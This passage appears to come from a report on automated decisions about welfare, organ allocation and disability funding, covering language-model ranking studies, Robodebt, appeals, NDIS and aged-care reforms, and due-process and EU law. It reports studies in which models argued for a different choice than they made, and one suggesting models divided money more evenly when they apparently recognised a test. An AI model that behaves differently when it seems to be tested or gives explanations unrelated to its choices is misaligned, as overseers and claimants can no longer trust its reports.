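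If an official holds a knockout contest, the order of the comparisons decides who gets the place.

| First comparison | Winner | Then faces | Gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Beth | Amir | Carl | Carl |
| Beth and Carl | Beth | Amir | Amir |
| Amir and Carl | Carl | Beth | Beth |

If a language model chooses Amir over Beth, Beth over Carl, and Carl over Amir, counting wins doesn't help, because each claimant has one. A program that uses only a sample of the comparisons can produce a clear ranking by accident. If it leaves out the comparison between Carl and Amir, it ranks Amir first, Beth second and Carl third, which hides the contradiction.

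Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured how often this happens. They used the same St. Louis households and 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a small version of DeepSeek R1. The study's main measure is the coefficient of consistency:

consistency = 1 − (circular sets of three ÷ largest possible number of circular sets)

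The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93. In a large group, at most a quarter of all sets of three can be circular, which is roughly the share coin flips would produce. The scores therefore mean that about 2% to 5% of the sets were circular. Thirty claimants form 4,060 sets of three, so a 5% rate would produce about 200 contradictions.

The study also found that two runs of the same model put between 93% and 97% of pairs in the same order. This agreement is different from what the coefficient measures, because a model can contradict itself in the same way every time, and the program will then turn those contradictions into the same ranking. Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four sets of data but usually the most contradictions, while Llama had the fewest contradictions. Asking for more comparisons made the rankings more stable but left the rate of contradictions about the same.

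The models appear to have contradicted themselves even about people whose situations were quite different. With the real households and patients, the share of circular sets stayed roughly constant as the group grew. In a simulation that assumed contradictions occur mainly between people with nearly equal needs, where the order hardly matters, that share fell quickly.

### How much the wording matters

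Llama 3 8B ranked the same households in both studies. The rankings from its two runs were almost unrelated in 2025 but nearly matched in 2026. The studies use different measures of correlation, but this cannot explain such a large difference. For the second study, the researchers repeatedly revised the instructions to get consistent answers. They defined vulnerability, asked for a short reason, allowed ties, and set the models to vary their answers very little. It is not clear which change mattered most. The 2025 result therefore partly reflects the instructions, and it does not prove that language models cannot rank people consistently.

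The new instructions made the answers more consistent, but they also defined a household as more vulnerable if it seemed more likely to need homelessness services again within two years even after getting help. By that definition, Ruth, who would probably become homeless again even with a place in supportive housing, comes ahead of Daniel, whom the place would almost certainly help more. One sentence in a prompt thus determined whether the worst-off or those who would benefit most came first. As with need scores, consistency is not enough, because a model that always put foreigners last would get a perfect score on both of the study's measures.

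A model might misapply an agency's priority rule even if the prompt states it in full. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models whether donated kidneys suited particular patients. A kidney was suitable if the donor and patient had compatible blood types, heights within 12.5 centimetres of each other and weights within 15 kilograms. A few lines of ordinary code would have got every case right, but GPT-4o was right 69% of the time when the prompt omitted these criteria and 88% when it included them.

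### Does it matter whose fault it was?

Researchers often test moral choices with kidney transplants, because they already have data on how people choose between two patients. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose between patients who differed in characteristics such as age, drinking, health and number of dependents. The models agreed with most people when one patient was better on every count. When each patient was better on some counts, some models chose by a single characteristic. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People generally put age first but made exceptions.

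The models' answers also varied less than people's. In one set of cases, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. The models seldom chose a coin flip when the researchers offered one. Training on 3,960 human choices raised one model's accuracy at predicting people's decisions from 58% to 77%. A decision tree trained on the same data reached 78% with a rule that an official could read.

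A year later, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found almost the opposite, with models mostly choosing at random. The study tested 12 mostly newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each case involved two patients who needed a kidney, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. About 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. Models that reasoned at length did so only 9% of the time, and the others did so 25% of the time.

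The models rated the patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 out of 5, almost exactly the human average of 4.42, but judged it unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to their patients being otherwise identical, which left fault as the only basis for a decision. The models were also much less likely than people to blame a patient who could not have known about the risk. In this respect, their answers were closer to luck egalitarianism than people's were.

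*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that language models give heavy weight to whether people deserve help when they hand out money. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, read appeals for help with rent, medical costs or education and divided US$10,000 among the people asking. The appeals gave different causes for the hardship, based on the "control" criterion that van Oorschot studied, which is how responsible people are for their own need.

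| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Outside cause, such as a layoff, against the person's own choice, such as quitting a job | $469 more |
| Own choice against a stigmatised cause, such as being fired for drinking | $691 more |
| Stigmatised cause with an effort to change, such as treatment, against the same cause without one | $795 more |

An equal share among five people would be $2,000, so these differences are large. The models seldom split the money equally, even when the appeals differed only in the cause of the need. In similar comparisons, the models allocating kidneys chose at random. The studies differ in what was at stake, how they asked the question and, to some extent, which models they used, so it is hard to say why the results differed. But an agency could test a model on kidney allocation, conclude that it ignores fault, and then find that it gives less rent money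 to people who drink.

Better models may not solve this. In Lukk's tests, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro most closely matched the usual human pattern of judging who deserves help, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite matched it least. Matching that pattern more closely is progress only if the public is right about who deserves help.

### Proposing a division or choosing one

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models to divide goods fairly. One example has two people and three items. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

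| Division | Value to first person | Value to second person | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 3 to the first, item 2 to the second | 80 | 40 | Highest total |
| Item 1 to the first, items 2 and 3 to the second | 45 | 65 | Best result for the worse-off person |
| Item 3 to the first, item 1 to the second, nobody gets item 2 | 35 | 35 | Equality |

People often choose equality in problems like this. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely proposed an equal division unless it had some other advantage. Yet when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the fairest division from a list, they consistently favoured equal ones. Perhaps these two rarely proposed equal divisions because they could not calculate them. All four models are now obsolete, and newer ones that calculate better might not show this gap between what they propose and what they pick.

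Murray and colleagues found a similar problem with real patients from the US kidney waiting list. Gemini 2.0 Pro picked Black patients as its first choice less often when it did not have the patients' medical details. But when it ranked everyone on the list, removing those details moved more Black patients towards the top. Two auditors who used different tasks could therefore disagree about whether the medical details helped Black patients.

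### Changing a name or a nationality

Researchers can test language models for prejudice much as the journalists tested Rotterdam's model, by changing only one characteristic. Lukk used names that suggested different races and sexes. When the models rated appeals one at a time, they scored Black, Hispanic and Asian people 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than White people on a five-point scale. When they ranked appeals side by side, however, they placed Asian people slightly behind White people. These effects are all tiny.

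When the appeals were identical except for the names, nearly all the models divided the money equally. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the purpose of the test less obvious, the average gap between races rose from $36 to $121 and between sexes from $25 to $102. The models may have divided the money more evenly in the first test because they recognised it as a test. Some of the rise could also be noise, because the averages include gaps in any group's favour and the second set of appeals was more varied. Even in the second test, the cause of need affected the amounts much more than race or sex did.

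*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested the effect of nationality by having models play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to favour people from poorer parts of the world, while two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured people from richer parts. In a pilot test with one request at a time, every model approved every request, so the preference appeared only when the models had to choose.

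The larger models mostly favoured people from poorer countries. They used nationality as a proxy for poverty, without any information about the person's own finances, so a rich applicant from a poor country would have benefited. Academic favours are very different from welfare benefits, but a benefits agency should be wary of any model that draws conclusions about individuals from their nationality. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), an earlier study of immigration decisions, found that most nationalities had no significant effect, but it also found some bias towards more privileged groups.

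### Can the explanation be trusted?

Unlike a risk score, which is just a number, a language model can explain each choice in plain English, but the explanation may not describe what produced the choice. In the 2026 kidney study, the explanations were consistent with the choices. When models rated a patient as highly responsible but still chose at random, their written reasoning usually mentioned the responsibility and gave fairness as the reason for setting it aside.

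In their study of circular preferences, Pokharel and colleagues found that models occasionally chose one household and then argued for the other. The researchers used a second language model to work out which decision was final. An agency that sent such an explanation to a claimant would be giving reasons for a decision it had not made.

Studies of other tasks suggest that models' choices often don't match what they say. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports only limited agreement between the values that ten models endorsed and those they acted on. The models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) expressed more concern for others when asked about their preferences than they showed when playing games. Software agents in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) mentioned values such as sustainability in their reasoning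 but tended to pick whatever was convenient or prominently displayed. It is safer to test a model's explanation by changing the fact it relies on and seeing whether the choice changes too.

### From experiments to benefits offices

These experiments are a poor guide to how a model would behave in a benefits office. Most of the cases are short and tidy, whereas real files can be long, incomplete and contradictory. Lukk's results suggest that models may behave differently when a test is obvious. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already have successors, which may rank people more consistently or weigh fault differently. An agency would have to repeat the tests on the exact model and prompt it planned to use. If the agency could not send confidential files to an outside company, it might be limited to smaller models like those in the St. Louis studies.

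Pokharel and colleagues report that social services have already begun to use language models, often without much scrutiny. They cite an example from the Australian state of Victoria, where a child protection worker's use of ChatGPT in a court case led to a ban in 2024. The model assisted the worker but did not decide the case. In health care, Murray and colleagues report that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation has announced work on language models for allocating organs.

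A language model can influence who gets help even when a caseworker makes the decision. If the model summarises a claimant's file and leaves out that she sleeps in her car, the caseworker may rank her too low while believing the decision was entirely human. The claimant would probably never find out, because the file itself would be correct.

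## Can people contest an automated decision and have it reversed?

A claimant whose caseworker relied on a faulty computer summary cannot object to the summary unless she knows it exists. *Contestability* is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision that affects them, understand it, challenge it and have it changed. A legal right of appeal is only part of this. Australians who received Robodebt demands could appeal throughout the scheme, and so could the Dutch parents whose childcare benefit the tax authority reclaimed.

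### Seven steps

To overturn a wrong decision, a claimant has to get through several steps, and automated systems have failed at each of them.

| Step | What it requires | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person learns of the decision in time to respond | Centrelink sent eight letters to an address that Deanna Amato had left |
| Reasons | The explanation is specific enough to answer | Dutch parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no reply |
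| Data | The person can see the facts and the method behind the result | Arkansas had lost the data it used to set hours of home care |
| Burden of proof | The agency supports its own claim with evidence | Robodebt treated silence or missing payslips as confirmation of a debt |
| Payment meanwhile | Help continues until someone has reviewed the case | The Dutch authority suspended families' benefits before investigating |
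| Independent reviewer | Someone outside the agency can substitute a better decision | The highest Dutch benefits court upheld all-or-nothing repayments until 2019 |
| Correction for others | The agency fixes the same mistake in everyone's case | Robodebt continued for more than two years after tribunal members first ruled against it |

A failure at one step can make the others useless. The Dutch parents had access to an independent court, but for years it interpreted the law as the tax authority did. A strong step can also make up for a weak one. If payments continue during a review, a slow review does much less harm, and the agency has a reason to speed it up.

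### A visa cancelled by mistake

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes an immigration case in which a man lost his income for more than two months despite doing almost everything right. A benefits agency could easily make the same mistakes.

Mr D, as the Ombudsman calls him, had applied for a protection visa and held a bridging visa, which let him stay in Australia while he waited. The Department of Home Affairs refused his application, and he won his appeal at a tribunal. Three months later, another division of the tribunal dealt with his wife's application. It said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's application because the tribunal had already decided it and sent it back to the department.

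Someone entered the second decision in the department's records without the reason for it. The computer processed "no jurisdiction" as meaning that Mr D had never made a valid appeal, and in October 2023 it automatically and unlawfully cancelled his bridging visa.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which would have cleared up the mistake, but nobody read it. The department told him to apply for a new visa. It rejected his first application because it wrongly believed he had no visa case pending, and his second because nobody had reversed the cancellation. When he complained, officials replied that they could not review a decision they had already made, and told him to stop complaining. By then his employer had suspended him, and the family had no income. His third application succeeded. The department did not apologise or tell him he could ask for compensation.

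Mr D knew about the decision, had a lawyer and held the document that proved him right, but no official was willing to compare it with the computer's record. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that agencies must be prepared to check an automated result when someone raises a serious question about it.

The department accepted all six of the ombudsman's recommendations. These included apologising, telling Mr D how to claim compensation, and reviewing how staff record tribunal decisions and why the correction took so long. None expressly asked the department to search for other people whose visas the computer had cancelled because of a similarly incomplete entry. It's impossible to tell from one complaint how many there were, if any. An ombudsman can recommend that an agency reverse a decision but can't reverse it directly.

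### The rulings that changed nothing

Australians who disagree with a Centrelink decision can ask the agency to review it and then appeal to a tribunal. During Robodebt, that tribunal was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard Centrelink cases in two tiers. Its members could set a debt aside or send it back for recalculation.

Terry Carney, a law professor who had decided social security appeals for almost 40 years, ruled against income averaging in at least five first-tier cases in 2017. He reasoned that an average did not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, so the department had to find evidence for any debt it claimed. A claimant's inability to produce payslips was not evidence of a debt. Other tribunal members also ruled against averaging.

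These rulings helped the people who had appealed but hardly anyone else. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions in Centrelink cases, so a claimant with an identical debt could not find and quote Carney's reasoning. The rulings also did not bind other tribunal members, who could decide similar cases differently.

The department knew about the rulings and could have appealed to the second tier, which normally publishes its decisions. A dispute about the law could then have gone to the Federal Court, whose judgment would have applied to everyone. Instead, the department accepted the loss of individual debts without appealing and kept using the method.

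This is hard to defend even if officials sincerely thought Carney was wrong. The department could have appealed to find out whether the tribunal had misread the law, or changed its practice if it thought the tribunal was right. Because it did neither, it could keep losing cases without having to stop the practice.

In early 2019, Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued over her Robodebt, and the government then reduced it to zero. Because she no longer owed anything, her case ended without a ruling on income averaging. A court finally issued a public order in Amato's case that November.

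The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended that the government's social security agencies set up a system to identify tribunal decisions that raise important legal issues and bring them to senior lawyers' attention. It also wanted the tribunal to publish first-tier decisions with significant legal conclusions. Both changes would make it harder for an agency to treat repeated losses on the same legal issue as unrelated cases.

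### People without old payslips

The *burden of proof* determines who loses when evidence is missing. Robodebt put it on welfare recipients, although the government was claiming money from them. A person who had worked in a café in 2010 might receive a letter in 2016 or 2017 asking for proof of each fortnight's pay. By then the café might have closed and its owner might be hard to find. Bank statements helped some people, but they usually showed pay after tax, and Centrelink needed the amount before tax.

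The department had legal powers to get information from employers and banks, but Robodebt moved the work of getting that information to people who often had no records, no lawyer and little money.

Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people whose tax records do not match their reported income. Of these, 200 owe money. Half of the other 800 can find payslips that prove they owe nothing.

| Who must prove the case | People correctly charged | People wrongly charged | Debts missed |
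|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| The agency, which can get records for 70% of people | 140 | 0 | 60 |

If claimants must prove they don't owe a debt, two-thirds of the debts are false, even though the agency has given everyone a chance to respond. If the agency must prove the debt, 60 people keep money they should repay, and the agency has to pay staff to look for records. With an average debt of A$2,000, the agency demands A$800,000 that nobody owes under the first rule and fails to recover A$120,000 under the second.

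Agencies have good reasons to make claimants prove some things. Claimants know more about their own income than the agency does, so it is reasonable to ask them for recent payslips. A rule that always favoured people without records would also reward those who threw them away. These arguments are much weaker when the agency reopens a payment years later, especially if it never told people to keep records that long.

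### Why appeals miss most errors

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions. If 10% of the people affected appeal and 70% of those appeals succeed, the result is:

10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 appeals

1,000 × 0.70 = 700 decisions corrected

10,000 − 700 = 9,300 wrong decisions left

Better tribunals or more appeals would still leave most of the wrong decisions in place. If all 1,000 appeals succeeded, 9,000 of the 10,000 wrong decisions would stand. If twice as many people appealed and the success rate stayed the same, the tribunal would correct 1,400 and leave 8,600. But if the 700 successful appeals all exposed the same mistake, such as a wrong formula, the agency could check every file for it and correct the rest.

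People fail to appeal for many reasons unrelated to whether a decision was right, so a small number of appeals is weak evidence that an agency's decisions are sound. They may never see the letter, may believe the computer must be correct, or may be ill or too frightened of losing what they still have. In *NDIS reforms risk real harm without proper consultation* (2026), disability and legal groups warned that far too little legal help was available to Australians who needed to challenge decisions about their disability support.

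A high success rate is just as easy to misread. The agencies in this table each make 100,000 decisions, and only people with wrong decisions appeal.

| | Wrong decisions | Share who appeal | Appeals | Successful appeals | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Agency B | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 9,300 |
| Agency C | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 700 | 49,300 |

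All three agencies would report 1,000 appeals and a 70% success rate, although their error rates are 1%, 10% and 50%. A real agency would have to re-examine a random sample of its decisions, including ones nobody appealed, to estimate its error rate.

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for help such as personal care, equipment and therapy for about 750,000 people with disabilities. Lyons (2025) reports in the Guardian article *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* that people brought 7,132 new tribunal cases against the scheme's decisions in the year to June 2025, up 76% on the year before. The decision changed in 73% of cases.

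This is a bad result for the agency, but it does not show that 73% of all its decisions were wrong. There was fewer than one case for every 100 people in the scheme, and these cases were probably among those with the strongest arguments or the most at stake. Some decisions may also have changed because of new evidence or a compromise. The figures also do not show that the remaining participants had the right funding.

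### A new way of planning disability support

The Australian government wants to make NDIS funding more consistent by changing how it sets each person's budget. The change would also leave less for a tribunal to decide.

At present, staff at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) consider which supports a person needs and how much each should cost. Software helps draft plans, but staff can amend them. If the person appeals, a tribunal can change the plan itself. The Administrative Review Tribunal has handled these appeals since October 2024, when it replaced the tribunal that heard the Robodebt cases.

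The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026) explains what will replace this process:

1. An NDIA assessor has a structured conversation with the person about 12 areas of life, such as mobility, self-care and communication, and records how often they need help and how much. The questions come from a modified version of an existing assessment called I-CAN.
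2. A questionnaire covers the person's circumstances, including where they live and what help family and friends provide.
3. Some people have further assessments of particular needs, such as epilepsy or home modifications. There are 23 of these, and most depend partly on reports from health professionals.
4. Rules turn the answers into types of support, and a *budget method* turns those into money. It may use a price quote for home modifications, a standard price for a wheelchair, or an estimated number of hours for help with daily activities.
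5. An NDIA official, called a delegate, reviews the assessment and the budget and approves the plan.

A director at Australia's National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) told staff in late 2025 that the delegate approving a plan could accept the assessment or ask for a new one, but could not change the budget it produced. Lyons reports that the agency responded, "It is not an automated system." Trained people will conduct the assessments and approve the plans, but if nobody can change the calculated amount, the calculation determines how much help a person gets. In Arkansas, nurses likewise asked the questions while a formula set the hours of care. Australian aged care assessors have already lost the power to overrule an algorithm.

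### What a tribunal could still change

Officials have described the tribunal's new role differently. A senior NDIA manager told staff that, according to legal advice, the tribunal could order another assessment but could not change the plan or have an outsider carry out the assessment. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) instead says that the tribunal's legal role will not change. It will still stand in the original official's place and can arrange a replacement assessment.

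The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because in both accounts the tribunal would have to follow the budget method. A woman with multiple sclerosis might need 30 hours of help a week but get funding for 20. If the assessor did not ask about her falls at night, a new assessment could correct the mistake. If the assessor recorded everything accurately and the method allows too few hours for someone like her, the tribunal could find no mistake to correct. Under the present system, the tribunal could decide that she needed 30 hours and change her plan.

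To challenge the method, she would probably have to persuade a court that the rules were unlawful or persuade politicians to change them. Either would be much harder than showing a tribunal what happens to her at night. Asking for a new assessment is also risky, because the assessment can lower the recorded need as well as raise it.

The government has a serious case for the changes. The department says there is currently no standard way to collect information about what people need, which leads to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. The NDIA's *a new way of planning* says the changes will reduce the need for expensive reports and make budgets more flexible. Someone who cannot afford several specialists may do better with a free assessment than under a process that depends on who has the best evidence. If 73% of tribunal cases end with a different decision, the current method can hardly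 be reliable, and correcting those plans one at a time does not help people with the same needs who never appealed.

The objections mostly concern what happens when the new method is wrong. Disability groups argued in People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* that the changes appeared to narrow the grounds for challenging a decision. Others complained that they could not judge the system because its most important parts were undisclosed. Rare Voices Australia's *RVA Submission NDIS New Framework Planning Rules* (2026) listed the budget method, the rules for weighing evidence and the protections for people seeking review among the missing details. Guardian Australia reported that advocates called the plan "robo-planning". CathNews reported that an NDIA executive had confirmed to a Senate committee that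 the agency's modelling showed the system would save money.

Savings give the agency a reason to prefer a formula that sets lower budgets, and the tribunal would be unable to correct such a formula case by case. The savings do not prove that budgets will be too low, since better assessments could remove waste.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026) summarises 1,518 responses to the government's first consultation, held in early 2026. People wanted to see how an assessment led to a budget, and some wanted the raw scores. Many wanted to know whether algorithms would replace human decisions. The government acknowledged that it had not provided enough information and postponed the start from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027.

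### The law of August 2026

Parliament passed a separate NDIS law on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day. Its main purpose was to slow the growth of spending on the scheme. Every witness at the Senate's public hearings opposed the bill as it then stood, according to *Securing the NDIS for Future Generations Bill* (2026), a submission from the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations.

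The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the version of the bill that the government introduced in May. That version allowed the NDIA's chief executive to use computer programs to pay or reject claims and to approve plans made under the old system. The minister could later add other kinds of decisions.

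The bill also let the minister cut funding for a whole category of support by a percentage, even if this left people with less than the scheme considered reasonable and necessary for them. These cuts apply only to plans made under the old system. A tribunal cannot reconsider whether a cut was right, so someone who lost 20% of their funding could not recover it by proving they needed the money. Parliament can reject a cut. The Senate later protected some kinds of support and gave people who need 24-hour care a way to ask for more.

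Another part of the bill resembled Robodebt. A payment became a debt if the person did not keep the required record of it, even if they had spent the money properly. The Ombudsman warned that this could be "a very blunt instrument". The Senate's amendments, summarised in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), softened the rule considerably. The NDIA must tell participants that a debt exists and why, give them 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. People without the right record can offer other evidence that they received the service.

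These safeguards address notice, reasons and the burden of proof, all of which failed in Robodebt. Participants still have to find the evidence, but they know in advance that they have to keep records for only three years. The amendments also treat a request to reassess a plan as refused if the NDIA has not decided on it within 90 days, so the person can seek a review.

The details of the new planning system depend on eight sets of rules that the government has yet to finalise. A second consultation, on four of them, closed on 14 October 2026. The government had still not published the budget calculations when the consultation opened, and said it would provide them later in the year after more testing. It also promised drafts of all eight sets before the end of 2026. By the end of September the NDIA had completed more than 3,000 simulated assessments, according to its *Quarterly Report Q1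 2026–27* (2026). Adults will begin to move to the system in April 2027, and the government expects everyone to have moved by December 2030.

### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's property without due process, and the Supreme Court treats benefits as property once someone qualifies for them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had stopped people's welfare payments and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that recipients must have a hearing before the payments end, because stopping them earlier might deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Recipients must also receive notice with reasons, be able to present their case in person and question witnesses against them, and have an impartial decision-maker.

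Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court decided that the government could end disability insurance benefits before a full hearing. It weighed three factors:

1. how much the decision affects the person
2. how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help
3. the government's interests, including the cost of that safeguard

The Court thought that disability insurance recipients were usually less desperate than people on welfare, that medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, and that a successful claimant would receive back pay. Justice William Brennan disagreed, pointing out that George Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

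Suppose software cuts a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32, about the average reduction in the Arkansas lawsuit. The first factor strongly favours her because a state can repay missed cash benefits later, but it cannot retroactively provide the help she needed to use the toilet.

Whether a hearing can correct a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. If a nurse ticked the wrong box, a hearing before the recipient's care is cut would probably catch it. If the fault is in the table that assigns hours of care to each group, a hearing officer who has to use the same table can't correct it. It would be more useful to let the recipient and her lawyer examine the method, and to suspend it for everyone if it turned out to be wrong.

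For the third factor, suppose her care costs $20 an hour and a hearing takes ten weeks to arrange. Continuing the lost 24 hours a week until then would cost the state $4,800. If one cut in four is wrong, the state would spend $19,200 for each person it protected from a wrong cut. If only one in fifty is wrong, it would spend $240,000. A judge might order the state to continue care at the first cost but not the second, so the answer depends heavily on the error rate, which appeal statistics don't measure. Eldridge's lawyers faced the same difficulty when they pointed out that more than half of the people who reached a hearing won. The Court gave this limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence along the way.

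Federal Medicaid rules already let many recipients keep their services if they ask for a hearing before the cut takes effect. But the state may demand repayment if they lose, which can scare people with good cases out of appealing.

Judges have applied due process to automated budgets. Idaho cut support for adults with developmental disabilities and at first refused to reveal the formula it used, calling it a trade secret. The lawsuit *K.W. v. Armstrong* forced the state to disclose it. In 2016 a federal judge found that the formula violated due process because it was based on unreliable data and produced arbitrary results. The people affected could not have shown this from their letters, which gave only their new budget.

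### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. One of its exceptions allows such decisions when a national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Many benefit systems could rely on that exception, so Article 22 does not ban automated welfare decisions.

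Agencies could also argue that Article 22 did not apply because an official made the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's highest court limited this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

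The same reasoning could cover a welfare risk score. When the Dutch tax authority gave an application a high score, it suspended the family's payments before an official had reviewed the case, and it would be hard to argue that a human made that decision. A score that an official considers alongside a long interview is less likely to be covered, but the court did not say exactly how much reliance on a score is too much.

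In February 2025 the court explained what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of which personal data had been used and how they led to the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer can see.

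For a benefits claimant, this might be "we would have approved your application if our records had shown one child instead of none". A claimant who has a child would then know what to correct. This kind of explanation is less useful when the records are accurate and the rule is unjust. A Ghanaian parent in the Netherlands might have learned that a Dutch citizen would have scored lower. That would be good evidence of discrimination, but it would not give the parent anything to correct.

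Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an authority relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The person affected can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The right was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the other duties for high-risk systems, including developers' duty to give agencies the information they need to interpret results. Without that information, an agency would struggle to explain its decisions.

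The AI Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside Article 86. The GDPR would still apply, because Article 22 covers simple arithmetic as well as machine learning. A letter saying "we assumed that you earned the same amount in every fortnight of the year" would have told Amato what was wrong without her needing to see any code, provided that the letter reached her.

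## Should staff be able to overrule the algorithm?

An *override* is an official's power to replace an allocator's result in a particular case. On 1 November 2025, Australia took this power away from the staff who assess older people for care at home, about a year and a half before its planned change to disability budgets. Assessors who think the computer has set someone's funding too low can no longer raise it. By the end of November 2026, the Senate had voted to restore the override, and both the Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate committee had recommended doing so.

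The government removed it mainly because people with similar needs had been getting different amounts of help depending on who assessed them. Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment with a formula for a similar reason.

### From answers to a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool is the questionnaire and software that Australia uses to decide who gets help under Support at Home, its home care programme for older people. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers obtained under freedom of information law, describes most of the process:

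1. An assessor visits or telephones the person and records their health, abilities and circumstances. The tool includes 11 established clinical tests, on matters such as memory, depression and mobility, and the assessor uses the ones that apply.
2. A classification algorithm rates what the person is able to do.
3. It then considers how well existing help already meets the person's needs.
4. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complicated than that of someone else with similar abilities and help.
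5. The result is one of eight funding levels, a place in a separate home support programme, or a finding that the person does not qualify for continuing help at home.
6. A separate algorithm puts people who qualify for Support at Home into a priority category, which affects how long they wait.
7. An official called an assessment delegate approves the result.

The department insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence because it follows set rules, according to HelloCare (2025). The software does apply the same formula to everyone, but an official's email from October 2025 shows that the adjustment for compounding factors uses regression equations, formulas whose weights come from a statistical analysis of past cases. The official noted that the law sets out the two earlier steps but not these equations. An older person could therefore read the law carefully and still be unable to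 work out their funding.

Assessors can also type notes, but officials told a Senate hearing on 1 April 2026 that the algorithm does not use them. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the notes help the assessor write a support plan after the computer has set the funding. Suppose a woman says that she often falls at night, and none of the fixed questions covers this. The assessor can note the falls and plan around them, but the note will not give her more hours of care.

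### How the override disappeared

Early versions of the tool let assessors overrule it, including in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people. In April 2023 the department began a three-month live trial that collected 22,002 assessments, and it hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry advised that it was prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Its opinion relied partly on the possibility that a person would still make the final decision. The scope of the review did not include whether the system was good enough to operate without that person.

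A May 2025 guide for assessors still gave them the option to accept or adjust the tool's results, and the software had buttons for doing so. But according to evidence at the April hearing, the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget, a year before the guide came out, to remove the override. Either the guide was written without knowledge of the decision, or the decision was not yet final.

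On 31 October 2025, the day before the scheme began, the department issued a new manual. Assessors could now override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain kinds of short-term help, such as end-of-life care. They could not move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department explained that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 set fixed criteria for each level. In *Senate Speech* in March 2026, the opposition senator Paul Scarr objected that the section does not mention overrides. The objection is weak because officials need legal authority to depart from fixed criteria, and the Ombudsman later agreed that current law gives them none.

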